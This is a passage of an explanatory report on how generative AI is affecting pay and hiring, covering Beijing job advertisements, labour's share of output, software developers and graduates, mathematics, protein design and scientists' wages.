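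A February 2026 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, summarised by 凤凰网, found no direct link between exposure and pay overall, but signs of pressure in occupations that require little experience. In Autor and Thompson's terms, those are the jobs where the least expertise remains after AI takes over some of the tasks. Edlich and Slok cite a similar split in PwC's analysis of more than a billion job postings. Jobs where AI complements expertise grew twice as fast in number, and much faster in pay, as jobs where AI lowers the skill needed to get in.

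### Beijing

Low earners may have lost most in the United States, but a study of Beijing suggests that the best-educated lost most there. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, collected 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and matched them to 1,605 standard occupations. Five language models scored each occupation's exposure. The researchers then averaged the scores by neighbourhood, using the jobs advertised there in 2018, well before ChatGPT.

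Advertised pay in the more exposed neighbourhoods fell relative to the rest after 2022. The loss was about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure, or 14% after adjusting for the crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. In a test of whether this was due to chance, only two of 500 shuffles of the exposure scores among neighbourhoods gave a more extreme result.

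The *skill premium* is the extra pay that goes to more educated workers. He and colleagues found that the extra pay associated with exposure shrinks as the education that employers ask for rises, and turns negative for jobs that want a master's degree or more. Employers in the exposed districts kept advertising more high-skill jobs while the pay for those jobs declined, a pattern He and colleagues call a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI may let less educated people do work that used to require a degree, and that too many graduates may be competing for the work that remains.

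There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The relative loss was 17.5% in 2023 but only about 10% in 2024, which could be due to chance, even though AI improved and spread in between. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Baidu and its rivals opened their own chatbots to the general public only at the end of August 2023, so a 17.5% drop that year would be a very fast response. Hiring by Beijing's technology companies had also been weak for other reasons, and the adjustment for the crackdown relies on a neighbourhood's share of software jobs, a rough measure.

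The evidence on education is weaker still. The estimates that show the education premium shrinking also imply that, at average exposure, one standard deviation more education roughly triples pay. That is hard to believe, so at most their direction is informative. When He and colleagues tested the two explanations with the stricter before-and-after method, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

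The study also has the weaknesses of advertised pay data, and the average for a neighbourhood changes with the mix of companies hiring there. If He and colleagues are right, a degree is losing value fastest in the places where graduates most want to work, but one city and two years of data aren't enough to establish that.

### Freelance work

Changes in pay should appear early in freelance writing, translation and coding, where clients agree a new price for every job and no salary protects the worker. As mentioned earlier, demand for easily automated freelance work has weakened relative to demand for manual skills. That finding concerns how much work clients buy, and it doesn't show whether they pay less for the work they still buy.

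Average prices on a freelance platform would be a poor guide to whether pay has fallen, for the same reason as average salaries. Suppose a translator does nine routine documents a month at $50 each and one legal contract at $400. She earns $850 a month, an average of $85 a job. If clients start using AI for six of the routine documents, her average rises to $137.50 but her monthly income falls to $550. A useful study of freelancers would therefore track the same people's total earnings and count those who have left the platform.

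### Labour's share of output

*Labour's share* is the total of wages, salaries and benefits divided by the value of what businesses produce. In the American business sector outside farming, it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Some commentators treat the decline as a sign that AI is already moving income from pay to profits. Scheid (2026) put labour's share at 54.1% at the end of June, down from 55.3% a year earlier, and attributed the fall partly to AI.

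Labour's share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour, so it can fall while pay rises. Suppose an hour of work produces $100 and the worker receives $55.30. If output per hour rises to $103 and pay to $55.72, she has had a raise of 0.8%, but labour's share has dropped from 55.3% to 54.1%. After inflation, American wages and salaries also fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026.

AI's effect on labour's share of income is hard to separate from other causes. That share has been declining in the United States, Japan and most of Europe since about 1970, according to an analysis by Joel Suss of the *Financial Times* that Lichtenberg cites. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, says the record low arrived before the AI boom had begun. Earlier automation contributed to the long decline, and AI may speed it up, but the data don't distinguish the effects of the two.

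The size of the fall is also evidence against AI being the main cause so far. American businesses produce more than $20 trillion a year, so a drop of 1.2 points in labour's share is worth at least $240 billion a year. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI costs workers in their eleven occupations $28 billion a year. That figure is probably too high for those occupations, but even if it is right, it would account for little more than a tenth of one year's fall. They consider their estimate a minimum, because AI may also be affecting occupations below their cut-off.

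AI could lower labour's share without lowering anyone's pay. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $54. A new data-centre industry adds $3 of output but employs so few people that it pays only $0.30 in wages. Labour's share falls from 54% to 52.7% ($54.30 of $103), although every existing worker earns as much as before. A record low in labour's share is compatible with Restrepo's theory, but it doesn't show whether engineers' pay rose, fell or stayed the same.

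## Software development as the leading case

Labour's share is an average across all industries, but AI has spread through some much faster than others. Software development has probably changed the most, so it is the best place to check the theories of pay against what has happened.

### Why software came first

Much of the checking in software development is automatic because programs can be run. If an agent writes code to sort invoices by date, a test with a few known invoices shows within seconds whether it works. Trying AI first is therefore worthwhile even if the agent fails fairly often. AI companies can also use such tests to train models on huge numbers of coding problems without paying a person to mark each answer, which led to fast progress. The best systems solved 4.4% of problems on the SWE-bench test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to the November 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson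 and colleagues.

The people who build AI models write software for a living, so they know which tools would help them and can try a new one on their own work the same day. An agent can read and change that work directly because it is already on a computer, unlike a circuit-board engineer's physical prototype.

No licensing law stops employers from using code written by an AI agent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a bachelor's degree as the typical requirement for the job and mentions no licence.

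### Boom, bust and partial recovery

Indeed's index of developer job advertisements is set to 100 in February 2020. It more than doubled by 2022 as hiring surged during the pandemic, a bigger increase than in any other field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By 7 February 2025 it had fallen to 66, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data series *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, while advertisements for all jobs were about 10% above their 2020 level.

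Job advertisements for developers have risen by almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its Claude Code agent, while advertisements overall have fallen by 7%. Indeed Hiring Lab, which reports both figures, calls the timing hard to ignore but doesn't claim that agents caused the rise. In June 2026, developer advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and their index had regained about nine points after losing more than 130.

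The number of developers didn't collapse as job advertisements did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.53 million in May 2022 and about 1.7 million in 2025, though the two counts come from different series and the increase is approximate. Firms advertise to replace developers who leave as well as to grow. If a firm with 100 developers loses 15 in a year and wants to grow by ten, it advertises 25 jobs. If only eight leave the next year and it wants to grow by two, it advertises ten. Its advertisements have dropped by 60%, but it employs more developers than before.

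The recovery has favoured experienced people. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37% (some jobs were in both groups). By April 2026, more than 47% of developer advertisements mentioned AI somewhere, according to Fortune (2026).

### Beginners and seniors

The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies job advertisements, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code separated developer advertisements by experience. Lichtenberg (2026) reports their results in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*.

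| Developer advertisements | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Advertised pay rose by 26% for seniors and by about 20% for beginners, so the senior premium grew from 44% to 52%. Beginners' advertised pay peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025 and has slipped since. The number of advertisements for beginners has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's launch, according to the study. The article's summary gives the drop as 27%, but that figure matches the fall in beginners' share of advertisements.

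The timing of the shift towards experience suggests that AI was not the main cause, although Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the study, mainly attributes it to AI. In early 2022, the share of advertisements for beginners was 8.6 percentage points larger than the share for ten-year veterans. By early 2023, the veterans' share was larger, and three years later the gap was 1.8 points. At least 8.6 of the 10.4 points of change therefore came within about a year, by the end of which ChatGPT was only a few months old and no agent could do a junior developer's job.

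Indeed found an even larger shift across all the occupations most exposed to AI, where the entry-level share of advertisements fell from 29% to 10% between 2021 and 2026 and the senior share rose from 22% to 47% (Duprey 2026, *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*). Advertised pay rose by about 46%, compared with 25% in the least exposed jobs. After ChatGPT's release, exposed jobs gained a pay premium of about 5.7%, but this falls to 2.4% after adjusting for seniority. More than half of the apparent premium therefore came from the shift toward senior jobs.

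Pay surveys, which cover everyone in the occupation, show smaller gains than advertisements. These are the official figures for software developers' annual pay.

| Position in the pay range | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% |
| Median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% |
| Highest-paid tenth earn more than | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% |

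Consumer prices rose by about 10% over those three years, so the median developer's pay fell roughly 3% in real terms. Average pay rose 11%, from $63.91 an hour to $71.20. Pay rose fastest at the bottom of the range, which could mean that low-paid developers got raises or that firms stopped hiring the beginners who usually earn those wages.

The survey leaves out nonproduction bonuses, which are a large part of pay at some technology companies, and is slow to reflect changes. Developers' advertised pay grew only 2.1% over the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

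### Computing graduates

The number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, Associated Press, 2026). Many of them entered the job market just as employers cut back. About 7.1% are unemployed, according to the Associated Press's analysis, and philosophy and art history graduates are more likely to have a job.

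The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an unemployment rate of 5.7% among all recent graduates in early 2026. Its latest figures by subject, from 2024 data, are 7% for computer science and 7.8% for computer engineering, according to Ngo (2026), *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. An earlier edition had 6.1% and 7.5%, and the Economic Innovation Group criticized the chart that spread those numbers in *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. These figures put unemployment among computing graduates only one or two percentage points above the average for recent graduates, but that is still bad news for people who chose the subject because it was supposed to be safer than average.

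Graduates who have taken any job they could find also don't count as unemployed. Damia Sargent finished a computer science degree in 2026 with $96,000 of student debt and works as a fast-food cashier while looking for work as a web developer, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). The New York Fed calls graduates like her *underemployed* because their jobs don't usually require a degree. The underemployment rate among recent graduates in all subjects is 41.5%.

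Colleges told Hollingsworth and Forster that most computing graduates eventually find work, but more often at small businesses than at large technology companies. Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI to its staff, and a year later he moved to an AI start-up. Foreign graduates have more trouble getting hired by small employers, because many of these employers have never sponsored an H-1B work visa and the Trump administration wants to raise the fee above $100,000.

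Students are turning away from computing. Enrolment in four-year computer science programmes grew from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. In autumn 2026 computing enrolment fell by another 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. If the two sets of four-year figures are comparable, four-year computer science programmes have about 181,000 students, a fifth more than in 2018.

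The number of new graduates will take longer to fall, though it is already falling at some universities. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14% (Bensen 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford*).

### What developers do now

GitHub, where many developers store and review their code, reported in October 2026 that AI agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier (Tech Times UK, *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, 2026). As agents write more of the code, developers spend more of their time deciding what it should do and checking that it does.

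Suppose our electronics firm wants its boards to shut down when they overheat. A developer used to spend a day writing and testing the code. Now she writes a specification that sets the temperature limit and requires the board to save its data first, and an agent produces the code and a set of tests in minutes. Every test passes, but when she reads the code, she notices that a broken sensor reports zero degrees, so that board would never shut down. The agent didn't test for that because her specification didn't mention broken sensors. If she had missed it too and a customer's equipment had burned, the firm would have been responsible, and her manager would have asked who approved the code.

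Analysing what users need and planning how the parts of a system fit together are mostly familiar work to experienced developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already put these tasks at the top of its list of a developer's duties. It treats *programmers*, who mainly write and test code, as a separate occupation with a median salary of $100,390, about a quarter less than developers earn. Agents have taken over most of the work the Bureau describes for programmers.

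The change is larger for beginners, because their job was to write simple code. Tracy Camp, head of the Computing Research Association, told the Associated Press that employers want people who can oversee AI tools without blindly accepting what they produce, and that experienced workers more often have this skill. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane University, said companies are asking for graduates who can step into something like a middle-management role. According to the Bureau's profile, however, new developers typically need no experience in related work.

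### Whether review is the bottleneck

The best evidence that human review limits output is Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increased the amount of code written far more than the number of software releases. With the newest agents, each release contains more than twice as many saved changes as before. The extra code could be waiting for people to check it, or developers who use agents might be saving their work in smaller pieces or abandoning more experiments because ideas are easier to try. Measuring how long finished code waits for a reviewer would separate these explanations.

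A bottleneck in review would explain much of the hiring pattern. Suppose the firm's software team has four seniors and six juniors, who each spend 30 hours a week on code. A change takes four hours to write, which anyone on the team can do, and two hours to review, which only a senior can do. The team has 300 hours a week and each change takes six, so it finishes 50 changes a week. Reviewing them takes 100 of the seniors' 120 hours.

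Agents then cut the work of writing each change to an hour of specification. The team has enough hours for 100 changes, but the seniors can review only 60. Two of the six juniors could write all 60 specifications, and the other four have nothing useful to do.

| | Changes a week | One more junior adds | One more senior adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Agents write the code | 60 | 0 | 15 |
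| Agents also cut review to half an hour | 200 | 20 | 20 |

Before agents, an extra junior was worth as much to the team as an extra senior and cost less. When review becomes the bottleneck, an extra junior is worth nothing. In the last row, agents also do most of the reviewing, so everyone's time is scarce again and extra juniors are valuable again, provided that customers want four times as many changes.

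The division between juniors and seniors is less clear in real teams, since some juniors review well and employers can train others to. But the example shows how the same tool could lead a firm to advertise for seniors and ignore graduates, even if AI doesn't do the whole job of either.

### Testing the predictions

In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute would cap developers' pay if agents could do everything a developer does. On the tasks that agents complete, compute costs around 3% of what a person would charge, so the median wage of about $65 an hour would be heading towards a few dollars. Instead it has fallen by about 3% in real terms in three years. Pay looks closest to capped at the lower end of the profession, where programmers' pay and numbers have both fallen and beginners' advertised pay has dropped by about 3% from its peak. A few months of advertisements are too little to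 tell whether that drop will continue. The absence of a cap is weak reassurance, because in Restrepo's model pay can rise until someone automates the last human step.

The record fits Autor and Thompson's theory better, at least for seniors, whose advertised pay has risen while employers ask for more experience. The gain is probably smaller than 26%, because some of that figure may come from a change in what "senior" means, as the share of advertisements asking for ten or more years of experience grows. Indeed's figure of 2.4%, for all highly exposed jobs, is a more careful estimate of the premium from AI exposure.

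The theory fits juniors less well. It predicts lower pay and easier entry for them, but their advertised pay rose by about 20% over four years and the job became harder to get. This may be because, as in the worked example, a firm short of reviewers has no use for more juniors, however cheap they are. The juniors firms still hire may also be better qualified than those they hired in 2022.

The prediction that demand for software will grow is the hardest to judge. Developer employment has grown since 2023, according to the Burning Glass study, and job advertisements for developers have recovered while others have declined. Both would be odd if customers wanted only a fixed amount of software. The American information sector, which includes software companies, grew from 5.3% of the economy in 2022 to 5.6% in early 2026. But that sector includes much besides software, and job titles suggest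 that a lot of the new hiring is for building AI. Companies would be hiring those developers during an AI investment boom even if code were no cheaper to write. The evidence supports growing demand for developers but doesn't show that cheaper code caused it.

Other causes could explain much of the slump in beginners' hiring. Laura Ullrich of Indeed attributed part of the weakness in technology hiring to overstaffing after the pandemic, according to CIO Dive. Rao accepts that over-hiring played a part but doubts that it explains the size of the decline, because hiring of beginners has also fallen among paralegals and marketing assistants. But the general hiring slump that EPI blames could still be a cause, since it would affect paralegals too. The tripling in computing graduates would also make first jobs harder to find, even if hiring held steady.

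Over-hiring is a poor explanation for what has happened since 2025, though. A firm that had finished shedding surplus staff would probably start recruiting at every level, but the recovery in hiring has mostly been for senior developers. AI is a more plausible explanation for this pattern than for the first collapse. The gap for young workers in the payroll records was still widening in mid-2026, which also supports the AI explanation.

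### Where senior developers come from

Developers become senior by working as juniors for several years. Camp warns that if hiring doesn't change, the industry won't have mid-career people in a few years. Her association has been urging companies to invest in beginners. Indeed's chief executive calls this a "vicious cycle", in which employers refuse to train the juniors who could become the seniors they want.

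Each firm's choice makes sense on its own. Suppose a graduate costs $114,000 a year and does work worth $80,000 a year while she learns. After three years the firm has spent $102,000 on her training. Her work might now be worth $173,000 a year to any employer, so if the firm pays her less to recover its money, she leaves. Every firm would therefore rather hire her in her fourth year.

Firms used to accept this because juniors did enough routine work to cover most of their cost. Agents now do that work, and they also increase the output a firm loses when seniors spend time teaching. Suppose a junior on the example software team needs five hours of a senior's time each week. Before agents, the team gave up less than one change a week to teaching and gained five from the junior. Once review is the bottleneck, it gives up two and a half changes, and the junior adds none.

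Beginners could pay for more of their own training by accepting lower salaries, and the recent slip in their advertised pay may be the start of that. But when review is the bottleneck, a junior who worked for nothing would still reduce the team's output by two and a half changes a week. Colleges can take on some of the teaching. Georgia Tech found out what the telecommunications company AT&T wanted from its interns, trained students for a month before they started, and plans to expand the scheme, though a month is a small substitute for years on the job. Using AI at work may not close the gap either, since Rao expects pressure to use the tools to the full to keep many beginners from developing their own skills.

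Higher pay for senior developers should eventually make training worthwhile again. The gap between advertised senior and entry-level pay grew from $42,000 in early 2022 to $59,000 in early 2026, which gives students a reason to enter the field and firms a reason to train their own senior staff. The response will be slow, because someone who starts a degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and won't have ten years' experience until 2040. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, thinks falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates.

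If agents learn to review code as well as they write it, there will be no shortage of senior developers, because firms will need far fewer of them for each change. An employer who expects that by 2030 has little reason to train anyone now. If the agents turn out not to be good enough, that employer will have to compete for the few experienced developers with every other firm that chose not to train.

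## Engineers and scientists outside software

AI spread quickly through software partly because a test can show within seconds whether a program works. People who design bridges, batteries or drugs usually have to build something and test it, which can take weeks or years. Outside software, AI should therefore spread most readily in fields where checking is quick and cheap, and mathematics is the closest to software in this respect.

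### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He worked with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI had already released a large batch of AI-written mathematics, some of it in Lean.

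Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving towards one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument and, by Alpöge's account, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians normally take months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Here AI did much of the work of finding the proof and Lean checked it, tasks that both used to need highly trained people.

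No one has yet explained the proof. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no one has read all 17 million lines, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should get less credit for proving something first and more for "digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proofs of them. That work could occupy many mathematicians, unless AI becomes as good at explaining proofs as it is at finding them.

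Hardly anyone buys proofs, so cheap ones don't undercut a mathematician's pay the way a $4 simulation undercuts the circuit-board engineer's. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that Archimedes advised a king, Fermat had a day job in law, and states didn't begin paying for pure research until the seventeenth century. Today most research mathematicians earn a university salary that also covers teaching, and universities won't cut it just because proofs have become cheaper.

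The threat to beginners is more direct. Universities use published theorems to judge whom to hire and promote, and a list of theorems is weaker evidence about a candidate if a model could have proved them. Tenured professors keep their jobs either way. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that students and untenured faculty are understandably "freaking out". He thinks some of the worry is misplaced, because mathematicians have never agreed on whether their job is to discover new results or to help people understand them.

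The mood among mathematicians seems to have darkened over 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia before the Riemann proof, and many expected AI to complement their work for the time being. By October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) was describing grief and anger. Both articles report how mathematicians feel, and universities could keep hiring as before even if their mathematicians despair.

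### Protein design

Many drugs work by attaching, or *binding*, to a particular protein in the body, so an early step in developing a drug is finding a molecule that binds to that protein. Specialised AI models have designed such molecules for several years. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, general-purpose models did part of this work by reasoning and writing code.

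GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test in the laboratory. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%, or about one in nine) bound, including at least one for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The specialised model RFdiffusion achieved 19%, or about one in five, in the paper that introduced it, but the two experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough.

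The GPT-6 models did much better at altering proteins that already worked. When they rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. When they redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound.

Anthropic gave its models more of the job of designing proteins. It put the working knowledge for a design project into one prompt, which didn't specify a binding site or sequence for any target. Two Claude models worked for 24 to 48 hours on each of 16 targets, and no person took part in the design decisions. The models researched each target, chose where a protein should attach, installed and ran open-source design software, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured them. Fifteen targets gave usable measurements, and Anthropic reports designs that bound to the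 target for 14 of those.

Adaptyv, a laboratory that tested the designs, didn't know which Claude model had produced which protein. But Anthropic chose the targets from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions and benchmark, so scientists had already worked on all of them. A target that nobody has studied could be much harder.

In Anthropic's test, AI replaced the computational biologist who plans a project and runs the software, but not the people who decide which target is worth pursuing or those who make and measure proteins. A protein that binds must still be shown to be safe and to work in animals and then in patients. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict falling pay for people whose main expertise is running design tools, since a prompt that anyone can copy now contains much of that expertise, and rising pay for people who know which proteins matter in a disease.

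### Why returns to intelligence may level off

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu argue that physical limits restrict what cheap intelligence can add to the economy. They treat the economy as needing both intelligence, meaning work that someone could do entirely on a computer, and physical inputs such as machines, materials and people on the spot. More intelligence makes better use of the physical inputs, but once those are used almost perfectly, further intelligence adds almost nothing. They call this *intelligence saturation*. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball batter, who couldn't reach some balls even with an infinitely clever brain.

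Their examples are cars, classrooms and clinics, but the argument fits laboratory work well. Suppose a laboratory can make and test 300 proteins a month. If 11% of its designs bind, it finds 33 binders. A model whose designs bind half the time raises that to 150, and a perfect model raises it to 300. After that, the laboratory can find more binders only by testing more proteins.

The general version is

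Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, P is the physical input and I is intelligence. The weight τ sets how much the physical input matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu use τ = 0.20 and ρ = −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. The table applies their values to research, with both inputs starting at 1.

| Intelligence | Output with the same laboratories | Output with twice the laboratories |
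|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At the start, intelligence is scarce, and doubling it raises output by about 70%, while doubling the laboratories raises output by 12%. Once intelligence has grown a hundredfold, doubling it again raises output by 9%, while doubling the laboratories raises it by about 75%.

The ceiling of 11 is only as reliable as the two values used to calculate it. Kording and Marinescu took ρ from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, and they chose τ to illustrate a case where pay rises and then falls. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the ceiling drops to 5. With 0.9, it rises to nearly two million, which is effectively no ceiling. Both elasticities are within the range Kording and Marinescu test.

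The evidence offered that saturation already affects research is that each researcher's contribution to growth is falling by 8–10% a year. Saturation could explain this decline, but it would also happen if the easy discoveries were gone and laboratories had plenty of spare capacity.

In the model, people move into physical work as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Their growing numbers push pay down, but cheap intelligence also makes each physical worker more productive, which pushes pay up. With a fixed amount of AI, pay first rises and then falls. If the amount of AI keeps doubling every six months, pay rises and levels off without falling. Marinescu has said that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. The paper roughly estimates that computers had already automated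 about 14% by 2018.

"Physical" work here means any work that someone has to do in person, including surgery and arguing a case in court. A chemist at the bench therefore does physical work, but one who only analyses data does not. In the model, all workers are identical and can switch freely between physical and other work. In reality, a theorist can't become a good experimentalist in a month, and would lose income while learning.

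### Whether AI can speed up the physical steps

The saturation argument weakens if AI can also make experiments faster, cheaper or less necessary. Suppose our circuit-board engineer's project takes 16 weeks, with four weeks of design followed by three four-week rounds of building and testing a prototype. If AI makes the design instant, the project still takes 12 weeks. But if better simulation also catches enough faults to save one round, and an automated test bench cuts each remaining round to three weeks, the project takes six.

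Some physical steps are already getting cheaper. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a model connected to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks proposed and ran experiments, then used the results to choose the next ones. This cut the cost of producing protein by 40%, so a laboratory with a fixed protein budget could make about 1.7 times as much. That gain is small compared with the fall in the price of AI.

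Robots have become cheaper much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu put the average industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. Some steps can't be sped up much even with more money, such as a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Restrepo predicts that computers will eventually supply nearly all research effort, but his prediction doesn't cover such waiting. On some engineering projects, a licensed engineer also has to put a seal on the design.

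If AI learns to replace experiments, research output will grow faster, but scientists could be paid less. In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, the more easily intelligence can replace physical inputs, the more output rises and the further pay falls as automation nears completion. Bench scientists are therefore protected only as long as their experiments can't be simulated well enough.

### The study that MIT disowned

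For about six months, a single paper seemed to show how much more scientists produce with AI. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an American company that had given an AI tool for inventing materials to some of its more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's account of the paper, teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations. The best tenth of scientists supposedly became 81% more productive.

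The paper seemed to report the kind of trial the field lacked, a large one inside a company that tracked scientists for years and measured inventions instead of time saved. *The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature*'s news section covered it, and other researchers cited it dozens of times. Daron Acemoglu, who had won the Nobel prize in economics weeks earlier, promoted it.

Acemoglu and David Autor, both acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, because the author had not requested this himself. Privacy rules stop MIT from publishing what its review found, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiment ever took place.

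In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a materials physicist lists several warning signs that were visible from the start. The retracted paper's sole author was a second-year student, yet the study needed the cooperation of a huge company, and the experiment supposedly began years before his doctorate. The paper had one tool designing ceramics, glasses and polymers, which are so different that specialists wouldn't expect one method to suit them all. Almost every measure gave a clear result, which is rare in real data. The physicist had read the paper earlier and believed it.

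Readers at the time also found it odd that the best scientists gained most, because in most trials AI helps weaker workers more. That alone is little reason to doubt the result, since the Kenyan business study found the same pattern. Anyone who relied on the result would have expected AI to widen pay gaps between scientists, but the evidence for that expectation is now gone.

AI may still help materials scientists, even though the paper was disowned. One commenter on the physicist's post said that firms selling machine-learning tools for materials research had reported for about a decade that the tools cut the number of experiments needed by 50–70%. If so, the same laboratory could finish two to three times as many projects. These are sellers' claims, and they are about the number of experiments, not the effect on scientists' jobs.

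### Pay and hiring

Recorded AI use is much lower in physical engineering than in programming. In Edlich and Slok's figures, real pay rose between 2022 and 2024 for both computer hardware engineers and mechanical engineers. The rise for hardware engineers may partly reflect demand for AI chips, in which case AI raised their pay before it could do enough of their work to lower it.

Scientists did worse over the same two years, with average real pay falling for chemists, medical scientists, biochemists and computer research scientists. It is hard to blame AI for this, because biochemists are a third as exposed to it as chemists but lost almost five times as much. The composition effect may explain part of the fall, since the number of jobs grew in three of the four occupations.

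These figures provide little information about new PhDs. The government survey collects pay by occupation from employers, but not workers' degrees or when they earned them. The average for biochemists therefore combines first-year researchers with people thirty years into their careers. The figures also stop in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents.

The payroll records are more recent but only a little more helpful. The 19% gap for young workers extends beyond software, but it is much smaller in occupations where most workers have degrees, and nearly all engineers and scientists work in such occupations. A graduate mechanical engineer therefore has less reason to worry than that figure suggests.

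In universities, cuts to research funding are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for weak hiring. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of federal research grants, and several leading universities froze hiring. Coding agents were coming into use at the same time, so either the cuts or AI could explain a fall in academic vacancies since then. Comparing types of research could help separate the two, because funding cuts affect laboratories that depend on federal grants, while AI affects work that can be done on a computer.

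| | Employers that rely on federal grants | Employers that pay from their own revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based research | −35% | −15% |
| Bench research | −20% | 0% |

In both columns, vacancies for computer-based research fall by 15 points more than those for bench research, and this difference is the part of the decline that AI could explain. In both rows, employers that rely on grants cut vacancies by 20 points more than other employers, which points to funding. Using the top-left figure alone to measure AI's effect would attribute to AI more than twice the decline it could explain.

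The two causes would be harder to separate in real data, because each can look like the other. New PhDs who can't find a university post apply to companies, and the extra competition can lower starting pay in industry even if companies don't use AI. A company that moves money from salaries to computing because of AI will appear to have cut its research staff for budget reasons.

If Kording and Marinescu are right, funding cuts also do more damage as AI improves. Grants pay for salaries, but also for laboratories, equipment and materials, which become the scarce inputs when ideas are plentiful. In their simulations, doubling the stock of physical capital makes pay rise faster and peak higher as automation proceeds. A government could therefore help protect scientists' pay from AI by building more laboratories, while cutting laboratory budgets would leave scientists with more machine-made designs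 than they could test.

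## What degrees and licences protect

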